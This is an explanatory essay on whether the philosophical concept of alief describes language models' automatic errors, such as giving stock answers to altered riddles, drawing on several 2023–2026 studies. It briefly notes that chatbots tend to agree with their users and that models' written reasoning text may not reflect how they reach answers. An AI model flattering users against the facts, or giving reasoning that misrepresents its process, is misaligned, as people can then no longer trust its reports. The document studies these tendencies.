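# Is alief a useful category for automatic associative responses in language models?

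## What is an alief, and how does it differ from a belief?

An alief is an automatic mental state, shaped by habit or inheritance, that can conflict with what a person believes. Someone who shrinks back from a glass walkway may believe that it is safe but *alieve* something closer to "cliff, frightening, get back". The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler introduced the term in *Alief and Belief* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2008), which argues that belief, desire and imagination together cannot explain such reactions. The proposal remains controversial, and some philosophers, including Eric Mandelbaum and Eric Schwitzgebel, think we can describe the mind without aliefs.

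Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes show outwardly similar behavior. A cue in the prompt triggers a quick response that conflicts with the answer the same model gives when asked directly. Whether "alief" is a good word for this pattern depends on what Gendler meant by it, which she explained mainly through examples.

### Gendler's cases

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. Gendler quotes a newspaper report about a woman who gripped the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, and did not dare move toward the transparent middle. People who walk out there believe that the structure will hold, since they would not step onto it if they really doubted that. But their alief, as Gendler puts it, is "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place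 to be!", together with an urge to get off.

The fudge example comes from an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his team. They gave people a piece of good chocolate fudge to eat, then offered them two more pieces that the participants knew came from the same source. One was shaped like a disc or muffin, and the other looked surprisingly like dog feces. People were very reluctant to eat the second one. They believed it was ordinary fudge and would say so without hesitation, but they alieved "dog-feces, disgusting, refuse-to-eat".

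Gendler once flew to Baltimore after leaving her wallet at home in New Haven. She borrowed cash from a friend, explaining that she needed it because she didn't have her wallet. Then, while rooting through her bag, she said that it was a lot of cash to carry loose, so she would just put it in her wallet. She believed that the wallet was several hundred miles away, but she alieved, roughly, that here was a bunch of money, that it needed a safe place, and that it was time to "activate wallet-retrieval motor routine now".

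Gendler attributes a belief to people in these cases because they affirm it when asked, would bet on it, and draw conclusions from it, and because their behavior as a whole fits it. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel observes in *Gendler on alief* (2011) that Gendler seems in effect to identify belief with the answer a person would give if pressed. That answer is the person's *endorsement*, and it is the easiest of these signs to collect from a language model. A model's endorsement is what it affirms in reply to a direct question, whether or not it believes anything.

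Gendler considers several ordinary explanations for a mismatch between belief and behavior, and none of them fits these cases. A card player who hides a winning hand acts against a belief to mislead an opponent, but the people who refuse the fudge aren't trying to mislead anyone. A self-deceived parent cannot admit the truth about a child's crime, but the visitor clutching the guard's arm readily admits that the floor is solid. Doubt can also make people hesitate, but it doesn't explain why people in Rozin's study threw darts less accurately at photographs of people they liked. Nobody was relieved afterwards that the person pictured was unharmed, which suggests they had never doubted it.

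Forgetting is harder to rule out. Gendler replies that people balk at soup from a brand-new bedpan even while they hold the thought "this is a completely sterile bedpan" clearly in mind. The evidence is weaker in the wallet case, because it consists of Gendler's recollection of vividly thinking, while rummaging for the wallet, that it was in New Haven. A lapse of attention would have looked much the same to a bystander. The wallet case also involves no strong feeling, so the argument rests mostly on the Skywalk and fudge cases.

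Gendler explains the reaction to the Skywalk by association. Stepping onto it sets off a train of associations and motor routines, just as stepping onto a wooden porch does. On the porch, those routines fit the intention to walk across a floor the walker believes is solid, so nobody notices them. On the glass, the walker sees what looks like the edge of a cliff, which causes anxiety and readies the muscles for retreat, and the mismatch between sight and the sense of balance adds dizziness. These responses compete with the intention to walk on. Gendler calls this kind of alief *belief-discordant* because it runs against what the person believes. She thinks aliefs also steer plenty of ordinary behavior, but her argument relies heavily on cases of conflict because, when an alief and a belief would lead to the same action, behavior alone cannot show which of them produced it.

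### The definition and its parts

Gendler offers a provisional definition and expects some of its details to be wrong. A paradigmatic alief is a mental state whose "associatively linked" content has three components, one representational, one affective (a matter of feeling) and one behavioral. Features of the person's surroundings or inner life activate it, with or without the person's awareness.

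Gendler uses "content" in an unusually broad sense that includes feelings and tendencies to act. Philosophers mostly use the word for what a state represents, and often for *propositional content*, which has the structure of a claim, so it can be true or false and can serve as a premise in reasoning. Gendler uses "associatively linked" to mean that the items in the cluster tend to become active together, as "salt" brings up "pepper" without anyone asserting anything about either. The representational item may still be propositional or not, and conceptual or not, so the definition allows an associated cluster to include a complete claim.

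A typical active alief has a representation of some object or situation (a cliff), an emotional state (fear) and a motor routine that the body is getting ready to perform (retreat). The alief makes the action more likely, but the action need not follow. A visitor who strides across the Skywalk with a dry mouth has still had the alief. The cue can be a sight, a smell or a thought. Gendler suggests that people who merely read about Rozin's other materials, which included a piece of rubber shaped like vomit, are probably having a mild version of the alief as they read.

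She also distinguishes aliefs that are active now from aliefs that lie dormant. Both definitions rest on the notion of a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. With R for the representation, A for the affect and B for the behavior, they run as follows:

- S has an *occurrent* alief R-A-B when something in S's inner or outer environment activates a cluster of dispositions in S: to think R-ish thoughts, to feel A and to do B, all at once.
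- S has a *dispositional* alief R-A-B when there is some possible cue that would cause S to alieve R-A-B occurrently.

A person has a dispositional alief only if a cue would activate an association they already have, rather than create a new one. By this definition, nearly everyone dispositionally alieves "Vomit! Disgusting! Stay away!", even when they are not thinking about vomit.

"S alieves R-A-B" is a four-place relation between a person, a representation, a feeling and an action. Gendler wavered between this and a two-place form, "S alieves R", and noticed a natural drift toward an even looser form, in which visitors believe that the Skywalk is safe but *alieve that* it is dangerous. The loose form is convenient but slightly misleading, because "alieves that P" has the same grammar as "believes that P" and so makes an alief look like a second, contrary belief, even though the feeling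 and the action in the strict form are neither true nor false.

Gendler raises the worry, for which she thanks the philosopher Andy Egan, that an alief may be just a thought plus a feeling plus an impulse, in which case the bundle may not deserve its own name. She replies that needing three words to describe a state does not show that there are three states. The bundle might even come first, as in an infant's "Mama, warmth and comfort, purse lips to drink", with belief and desire separating out of it later. Nagel points out that the components seem to occur in a causal order, since the sight of the drop produces the anxiety and the anxiety contributes to the hesitation. That might suggest explaining the behavior by its components, but Nagel allows that the bundle could deserve a name if something distinctive limits the components or holds them together.

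The name itself is a play on the letter a. The fullest list of a-words is in a draft from October 2007, where Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, gives these features:

- *associative*: the items in the cluster call one another up;
- *automatic*: the cue sets the state off without a decision;
- *arational*: the state is neither rational nor irrational;
- *affect-laden*: it carries feeling;
- *action-generating*: it readies behavior directly;
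- *agnostic* about its content: it takes no stand on whether what it represents is real;
- shared with *animals*;
- *antecedent* to belief and other attitudes, both in a child's development and in the order of concepts.

The published version keeps "associative, automatic, and arational" as the reason for the name and says that aliefs are "typically" affect-laden and action-generating. Gendler thus leaves room for aliefs with no obvious feeling, for aliefs that ready no clear movement, and for clusters that mainly sharpen or dull attention. A language model with nothing like fear or disgust would fall outside the paradigm, but the definition would not rule it out on that ground alone. A companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler 2008), gives an even thinner definition that doesn't mention feeling. It describes an alief, roughly, as an inborn or acquired "propensity to respond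 to an apparent stimulus" in a certain manner. Many things have habitual propensities, so knowing that something meets this thinner definition tells us less about it.

According to Nagel's review, two features define alief. Its representation does not have to meet the norm of accuracy that applies to belief, and it can lead to behavior without a desire. The other features are either optional or shared with other states. Being automatic and associative is not enough to make a response an alief, because on mainstream accounts people form many beliefs that way. For example, a person who sees a friend across the street recognizes the face at once, without reasoning, and so forms a belief about who is there. A fast response to a cue is therefore weak evidence of alief, whether in people or in other systems.

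Nagel describes a difficulty with the claim about animals. If belief requires a grasp of the difference between how things seem and how they are, nonhuman animals may have no beliefs, and alief has to explain everything they do. But a hungry animal will go after a hard-to-reach store of food that a full one ignores, so desire seems to affect what it does. Gendler could reply that hunger and fullness produce different aliefs, but she would then have to posit a great many aliefs. Or she could say that desire strengthens and weakens an alief's effects, but then alief loses some of the independence from desire that was supposed to set it apart.

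### Belief, imagination and alief

To separate alief from belief and imagination, Gendler borrows the notion of *acceptance* from the philosopher David Velleman. To accept a proposition is to regard it as true in some way. Someone who believes that it is raining accepts that it is raining, and so does someone who imagines it, though only within the daydream. Unlike the imagining, the belief is defective if the sky is actually clear, and a person who finds out will drop it.

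Alief involves no acceptance. A cue triggers it by association, regardless of what the person thinks of the idea. For example, people hesitated to drink something containing sugar from a bottle they had themselves labeled "not poison", though a different phrase with the same meaning might not have troubled them. Aliefs also don't follow the facts as beliefs should, because they come more from habits and inherited tendencies than from evidence. But people can't freely choose what they alieve, as they can with what they imagine.

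Gendler illustrates how an alief can conflict with a belief using the philosopher Kendall Walton's example of Charles, who is watching a horror film about a green slime in a cinema. Charles can believe that the theater is safe while imagining the slime pouring out of the screen, and he does nothing wrong by any standard. But when the slime turns toward the camera, he shrieks and grabs his chair. He now believes that he is safe but alieves, loosely speaking, that the slime is about to attack him. On Gendler's view, this is a fault because it violates a norm of coherence between thought and behavior, though other considerations may outweigh it. The fault lies in Charles as a whole rather than in the alief, which is arational and so not open to criticism on its own.

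Aliefs and beliefs also differ in how people can control them. People can imagine nearly anything at will, but Gendler says that believing at will is close to conceptually impossible, and that alieving at will is impossible in practice because nobody can form the required associations just by choosing to. People can still induce both indirectly. Someone who tricks themselves into a belief has to lose sight of the trick, whereas a trick can produce an alief even while the person is aware of it. For example, someone who sets a watch five minutes fast knows that it is wrong but still feels a jolt of urgency when it shows 9:45 at 9:40.

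A critic could say that all this behavior reveals belief after all. On one well-known view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true, and the woman clutching the guard's arm acts very much as if the glass might give way. The British philosopher H. H. Price took a middle position on similar cases. He said that people who step into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder have a *half-belief* that ladders bring bad luck. They drop it when it becomes inconvenient, so if they are late for a train, they walk under the ladder without any unease.

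Gendler accepts this for ladders but denies it for the Skywalk. Suppose the station lies across a chasm fifty feet wide and a thousand feet deep, with a glass bridge over it, or that one's child is in danger on the far side. Gendler expects that she would cross to save the child, and that she would shudder despite being completely certain the bridge was safe. How convincing this thought experiment is depends on whether readers expect the same of themselves, but it does describe a difference that someone could look for, which is that a half-belief disappears when the stakes rise, while an alief persists and has to be overridden.

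### How language models work

A language model operates on text in the form of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A dictionary of fragments can cover many languages without an entry for every form of every word; according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who want models to supply ratings of words, the dictionary of the model Llama 3 contains 128,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its dictionary as the next one. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) use the example "The capital of Germany is", after which a good model will put most of the probability on "Berlin". Multiplying these probabilities one after another gives the probability of a whole passage:

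$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

To produce text, the system uses these probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The model's *context* is the text it has been given and has produced so far. By 2025 the longest contexts had grown from a few thousand tokens to about a million, although models do not track everything in a long context equally well.

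The probabilities depend on the context and on the model's *weights*. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, and the weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, which programmers don't write by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an algorithm adjusts the connections during training whenever the model makes mistakes.

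Most of this happens in *pretraining*. The model predicts the next token of an existing document, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions of such steps, the model is very good at continuing text. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that predicting text does not explicitly include the ordinary goals of human language use, so developers train the model further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use people's comparisons between outputs to train a second model, the reward model, whose scores then guide more changes to the first model's weights. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) groups methods of this kind under post-training, which adapts a next-token predictor to useful tasks. Pretraining and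 later training both change the weights, and the model does not store approved opinions separately from habits.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so anything a user tells it can affect its answers only through the context. Many recent systems write *reasoning text*, which is a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links this technique to marked improvements in mathematics, coding and science. Reasoning text joins the context, so the final answer depends on it as well as on the user's prompt.

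### A tempting parallel

Gendler's dispositional aliefs come from the past experience of a person and their ancestors, and they stay inactive until a cue triggers them. Similarly, a model's weights hold tendencies to respond that come from past training and have no effect until a prompt activates them. This suggests a possible analogy in which a tendency in the weights would correspond to a dispositional alief, and the activity that a prompt starts in the network would correspond to an occurrent one. A loaded word in the context would then affect the model roughly as the sight of the canyon floor affects the visitor on the glass walkway.

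The philosopher David Chalmers makes almost the same distinction for *propositional attitudes*, the family of states that includes belief and desire. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, so that belief is dispositional. When the same person actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgment is occurrent. Chalmers (2025) suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a neural network's weights would encode the dispositional attitudes, while its activations, the values its units take as it processes a particular input, would encode the occurrent ones.

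But Chalmers's examples are a belief and a judgment. The mapping applies to any state that has both dormant and active forms, so it gives no reason to call a particular tendency an alief rather than a belief. A model's answer to a direct question also comes from the weights by way of activations. If every tendency in the weights were a dispositional alief, the model's endorsements would be aliefs too, and no beliefs would remain for a belief-discordant alief to conflict with.

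A more basic obstacle is that Gendler defines an alief as a state in the brain of a conscious subject, which, read literally, excludes every language model now in use. Chalmers avoids the corresponding problem for belief with *generalized* propositional attitudes, which do not presuppose a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. A defender of alief in models could likewise look for a state that functions as an alief, without deciding whether the model is conscious or feels anything.

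The Implicit Association Test compares how well people handle different pairings of categories, and psychologists often take uneven performance as a sign of underlying associations. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) examines similar unevenness in models but treats it as a property of how their responses are distributed when pairings compete, with no attitude or belief behind it. The parallel between weights and dispositional aliefs is therefore a hypothesis, and the statistical explanation is simpler. Uneven responses fit both, so evidence for alief in particular would have to concern the features that distinguish it from belief, especially the lack of acceptance and the direct link from cue to action.

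## Which language-model responses look like aliefs?

A model's response can only be belief-discordant if it conflicts with something the model endorses. This suggests a first test, which a response passes if, in the same context, the model affirms a claim when asked directly but answers a task as if the claim were false. The best candidates so far are responses to altered versions of famous riddles, where models often repeat the well-known solution even though the new wording rules it out.

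The task and the direct question have to share the same context because a model's answers depend heavily on it. A model that gets a fact right in one chat and wrong in another may have received different information. On the Skywalk, a friend can ask a visitor whether the glass is safe while she is still clutching the side. With a model, we can do the equivalent by copying the context and giving the task in one copy and the direct question in the other. Asking both in a row is easier but less reliable, since the first answer becomes part of the context for the second. Affirming P first reminds the model of P before it does the task, while a model that has just made a mistake on the task may defend it or apologize for it when asked about P.

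Passing the test does not by itself make a response an alief, because the test only detects a conflict. Many responses could show such a conflict, including biased associations in a model that rejects the stereotype, or a claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 from a model that can correctly explain how decimals work.

### The altered surgeon riddle

In the original riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the father dies. The boy needs surgery, but the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and the riddle stumps people who assume that surgeons are men.

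One altered version of the surgeon riddle removes the puzzle. An "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says that he can't operate on his own son, and the prompt asks how this is possible. In a shared chat, Mistral AI's assistant, Le Chat, contradicted the prompt by answering that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and added that the riddle highlights gender biases.

Claude Sonnet 4 made a subtler mistake with the same prompt, in a transcript that GitHub user simonw (2025) posted. It wrote that the surgeon was male but still treated the prompt as a trick question, suggesting that the boy had two fathers, one of whom had died in the crash. The prompt doesn't mention a crash, so the model must have taken it from the original riddle. When the user asked why the surgeon couldn't be the boy's dad, the model immediately agreed and wrote that it had been overcomplicating things.

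This comes close to passing the entry test, but the follow-up question practically contains the answer, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. The answer to a neutral question, such as "How is the surgeon related to the boy?", asked in a separate copy of the context, would be better evidence of endorsement. The model's first answer also doesn't clearly deny P, since the boy could have two fathers, one of them the surgeon. The Mistral answer does deny P, but nobody in that chat asked the model about P directly.

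Single transcripts also can't show how often an error occurs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about arguments against mentality in language models, reports that models still give the stock answer even when the dead parent is explicitly the boy's mother. Studies of larger sets of altered puzzles better show how common such errors are.

### How often models give the stock answer

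Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. In one of them, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. They can never all end up the same color, but proving this takes some work. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they plainly can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

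All ten models did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% correct to 19.6%. Models that write reasoning text before answering did better but also fell, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8% and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. The researchers also read the solutions of eight models and found that many contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. About a fifth of the solutions from o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were wrong and matched the original solution almost exactly. A correct answer could also rely on the original solution. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes by adapting the old proof, but it never described the simple pairing.

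Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on altered versions without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. Each model answered each item ten times, without writing reasoning text first.

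The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A group of 100 people showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they were nearly always looking for a trick that wasn't there (90.8% of errors). But the models differed a lot:

| Model | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
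|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had thus largely stopped making this error by mid-2026, while the others had not. The last column comes from a memory test that gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This fits the idea that familiar wording brings up the familiar answer. But Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still did well on the altered versions, so remembering the original doesn't make the error inevitable.

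In Fascendini and colleagues' study, models looked for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to real riddles and in 49.7% of their answers to riddles altered to remove the trick. Removing the trick made a difference, but not a large enough one. These results suggest a weaker conclusion than the one the paper draws, which is that models do not evaluate a problem's content to see whether it needs an inventive answer.

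A more serious limitation here is that neither team asked the models whether they accepted the changed premise. The results show that many answers conflict with the prompt. It is reasonable to guess that the models would have affirmed the premise if asked, but the entry test requires checking this.

### The pull of common text

Altered riddles may be an extreme case of a more general tendency. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would be sensitive to how probable an answer is as a piece of text, even on *deterministic* tasks such as decoding a simple cipher, where the input fixes a single right answer and its probability should be irrelevant. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence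 of words. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models decode ciphers.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. When a model has to choose between the right answer and a more common one, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{common} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{common})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{common})}$$

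The last fraction compares how probable the two answers are in general. In a deterministic task, the prompt rules out the common answer, so this fraction shouldn't matter. But if the network processes the prompt imperfectly, it may treat the prompt as strong but not conclusive evidence. If that evidence favors the right answer by 20 to 1, but the other answer is 100 times as common, the common answer ends up five times as likely.

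The cipher errors themselves are poor candidates for alief. Even on probable sentences, GPT-4 failed about half the time, so it may just have been bad at decoding. It is also unclear what conflicting claim it would have endorsed.

A question that went viral in February 2026 is a more promising case. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Most models answered "walk", even though the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, it measured the same preference for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is close.

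In both cases, the preference for walking fell with distance along a similarly shaped curve. The car wash lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, which changed the odds at least sevenfold in every model, but six of the seven models still preferred walking at short distances. So the need for the car affected the models, but the short distance outweighed it. This is a little like the Skywalk, where the urge to retreat competes with the intention to walk on.

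Models were still making this kind of error in July 2026. Li and colleagues wrote 100 everyday scenarios, each with a hidden requirement, and had people check them. When the requirement was that an object had to be physically present, GPT-5.4 chose the workable option in only 47% of samples. But these prompts never state the requirement, so a model may fail to take it into account. Across all the scenarios, adding a clause that stated the requirement removed most of the errors made by the three models that had missed hidden requirements most often. These models had missed them in 10% to 20% of samples, and they scored 11 to 16 percentage points higher with this clause than with an irrelevant one. This makes the car wash a weaker candidate than the surgeon riddle, where the prompt already states the relevant fact.

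The study also shows why the entry test needs a comparison case. A model might say "drive" just because it favors driving, whether or not anyone needs the car. Li and colleagues therefore gave each scenario a twin in which the requirement no longer applied, and subtracted one rate from the other:

$$S = P(\text{cautious option} \mid \text{requirement applies}) - P(\text{cautious option} \mid \text{requirement removed})$$

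A model that always picks the cautious option scores 0, and a model that picks it only when necessary scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a requirement that applied, but it chose the cautious option in 18% of samples where it was unnecessary, so it scored 0.82.

### Ruling out other explanations

Gendler argued that her cases did not involve deception, self-deception, uncertainty or forgetting. Similar explanations could account for alief-like responses in models, and each needs a different control to rule it out.

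The closest counterpart to deception is role-play. A model playing Aristotle can assert that the sun goes around the earth, then deny it in an ordinary chat. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether playing a role also changes what a model treats as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past, and tested false claims that the character would have believed. For Darwin, one of these was that light travels through a "luminiferous aether".

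The researchers used a *truth probe*, a simple classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. Prompting the models to play a character changed their answers but had little effect on the probe's readings. Further training on 300 in-character answers per character had little more effect. In Llama, it raised the readings for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The researchers also presented these claims as the model's own statements and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model maintained the false claims 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims that the character would have accepted.

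Role-play can have a deeper effect than this. After more intensive character training, Llama defended the false claims 62% of the time, and the probe's readings rose by 0.12. These readings call for some caution because the probe may partly track how plausible or likely a statement sounds. Still, the results from the probe and the challenges both suggest that ordinary role-play mostly changes what a model says. A model can therefore contradict itself across roles without having anything like an alief. To rule this out, a tester should use the same role and instructions for the direct question and the task.

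The surgeon prompt assigns the model no character, but the model could still be playing along, either by giving the answer people usually expect or by treating the question as a misremembered riddle. The word "emphatically" makes a slip by the user unlikely. A tester could also tell the model that the wording is deliberate and the question is literal.

Something like self-deception can happen in reasoning text. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example using the classic puzzle in which rabbits breed and their numbers follow the Fibonacci sequence. The paper's version makes the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. It may therefore no longer have endorsed the original premise by the time it answered. A tester can check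 by asking about the premise again after the reasoning text. If the model denies the premise, its answer isn't belief-discordant.

A model may also be unsure of P. Gendler's example of doubt in *Alief and Belief* is someone who says it won't rain but hesitates before leaving the umbrella at home. A model that affirms P in 60 samples out of 100 is in a similar position. Researchers can control for this by asking the direct question many times, in several wordings, and counting P as endorsed only if the model affirms it nearly every time. Repeating the task also shows whether the wrong answer is stable. Li and colleagues sampled each prompt seven times and found that the models' choices were mostly consistent, so random variation explains few of those errors. That consistency doesn't show how confident the models were about the requirement itself.

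We can test whether a model lacks the knowledge to solve a puzzle by giving it a version that needs the same reasoning but doesn't resemble the famous one. Malek and colleagues made such versions for 64 of their altered puzzles. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever two fans of different teams meet. All nine models in this comparison did better with the new wording. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52%, and o3's from 75% to 80%. So the resemblance to a famous puzzle causes some of the errors. But o3's gain was about three puzzles, and GPT-4o still got nearly half of the reworded puzzles wrong, which suggests that it often couldn't solve them in any wording.

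An example with invented figures shows how these controls work together. Suppose three models answer three questions about the altered chameleon puzzle, 100 times each and always from a fresh copy of the context. The direct question is whether the island has as many purple chameleons as yellow ones.

| Invented model | Affirms that the numbers are equal | Solves the chameleon version | Solves the football version |
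|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 15 | 94 |
| B | 97 | 12 | 14 |
| C | 96 | 78 | 80 |

Model A's wrong answers are belief-discordant, because the model affirms the premise and can use it but answers incorrectly when the wording resembles the famous puzzle. Model B's wrong answers reflect a lack of knowledge, since it can repeat the premise but can't infer what follows from it in either version. Model C can usually solve the puzzle, and its occasional errors are random and hardly depend on the wording.

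Someone who asked each model the direct question and the chameleon puzzle only once could easily confuse the three models. The chance that a model affirms the premise and then gets the puzzle wrong is about 83% for model A (0.98 × 0.85), 85% for model B and 21% for model C, so a single transcript like the one with Claude Sonnet 4 could come from any of them. The real models in Malek and colleagues' study gained between 5 and 19 points from the new wording, far less than model A's 79. But these are averages over many puzzles, and a model could behave like A on a few of them and like B or C on the rest.

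Forgetting is the hardest explanation to rule out, as it was for Gendler. The surgeon prompt is short, so the word "father" is still in the context when the model answers, but the model may not use it. Asking about the detail directly in a copy of the context shows whether the model can retrieve it, but not whether the model used it in the task. A tester could create a counterpart of Gendler's bedpan case, where the reassuring thought is clearly in mind, by having the model write that the surgeon is the boy's father and then asking, with that sentence still in the context, how the scene is possible.

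*Deflating Deflationism* compares the surgeon error to the *Moses illusion*. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. They answer before they notice the wrong name, and they take it back once someone points it out. The visitor on the Skywalk already knows that the glass is solid, and reminding her doesn't stop her from trembling. If a model stops answering "mother" as soon as it has written that the surgeon is the father, its mistake resembles the Moses illusion more than an alief. Claude Sonnet 4's quick retraction supports this comparison, but only weakly, because the user asked a leading question.

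## Do models have an automatic route, feelings and a readiness to act?

A visitor on the Skywalk can think about whether the glass will hold, or the sight of the drop can frighten her before she has thought about anything. Language models have no obvious counterpart to this difference. Whether a model is answering a riddle or writing out a proof, it computes each token by running the context through the same layers with the same weights. Each run is called a *forward pass*.

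Attributing aliefs to models runs into a problem under either of two definitions of "automatic". If a response is automatic whenever a cue produces it by a fixed procedure, without a decision, then every token a model writes is automatic, including those in its answer that the surgeon is the boy's father. If a response is automatic only in contrast to a deliberate one, then nothing a model writes is automatic, because it has no separate machinery for deliberating. Alief would cover either all of the model's output or none of it, so an alief could never conflict with a belief.

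But a similar argument would apply to people. Nagel describes a theory by the philosopher Peter Carruthers in which slow, conscious reasoning consists of repeated cycles of the same quick, unconscious operations that produce snap judgments. If Carruthers is right, careful thought has no separate mechanism either. It differs from a snap judgment because each quick operation starts from the result of the one before.

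Reasoning text gives a model something similar. In a single pass, an 80-layer network can carry out at most 80 layers of computation in sequence, however long the prompt is. If it first writes 500 tokens of reasoning text, each token goes back into the context, and the longest possible chain grows to 501 × 80 = 40,080 layers. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that this lets models solve problems that need too many dependent steps for any single pass.

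The best reply to the dilemma is that a model's immediate answers are automatic and its answers after reasoning text are considered. The distinction is not quite sharp, because even a six-word answer takes several passes through the model. But we can call an answer immediate if the model gives it before writing any intermediate steps. Experiments can check whether these answers behave like automatic responses in people.

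### Immediate answers and intuitive errors

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave models 150 problems based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people settle for a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. A late version of GPT-3 answered that the rice cooker cost $160, apparently by subtracting 40 from 200. The rice cooker actually costs $80 and the food processor $120.

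GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 86.7% of the problems and the right answer to 5.3%. It seems to have been responding to patterns in the wording. One type of problem contained a series of matching numbers. For example, if 2 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms, how long do 5 cleaners take to clean 5 rooms? The tempting answer is 5 hours, which continues the series, but the right answer is 2. When the researchers changed one number to break the series, the model got 86% of these problems right.

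The researchers also asked 50 questions that contained a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. GPT-3 replied that the gills were on the sides of the head, just behind the blowholes. It accepted the false assumption in 72% of these questions, although its answers to separate questions showed that it knew the relevant facts in every case. This result nearly passes the entry test for a belief-discordant response, but the model confirmed the facts in a different context.

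Adding "Let's think step by step" to the reflection problems raised GPT-3's share of correct answers only to 18%, and the model still gave the tempting answer 70.7% of the time. This counts against the idea that reasoning text gave GPT-3 a deliberate route, which should have corrected many of these errors. A reminder to check for untrue assumptions helped more with the trick questions, raising correct answers from 26% to 58%. Newer models made a bigger difference, with ChatGPT answering 79.5% of all 200 questions correctly and GPT-4 answering 97%.

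ChatGPT and GPT-4 often wrote out their steps, but Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, found that both stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented this. Models of that generation could therefore avoid intuitive errors without writing out their reasoning, and writing it out was not enough to correct such errors.

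People's quick responses can be accurate too. Nagel discusses a gambling experiment in which participants drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. They started to favor the better decks before they reported any feelings about them. By about the 50th card, the average participant had a hunch, and by the 80th most could explain their choice. Other researchers later argued that the participants had known more than the experimenters' crude questions revealed. But they agreed that people can choose well without consciously consulting what they know.

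### When reasoning text is not deliberation

Familiar wording can still affect models that write reasoning text, such as o1 and o3, which lost accuracy on Malek and colleagues' altered puzzles. The reasoning text can also be misleading. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether the written steps are sound may have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

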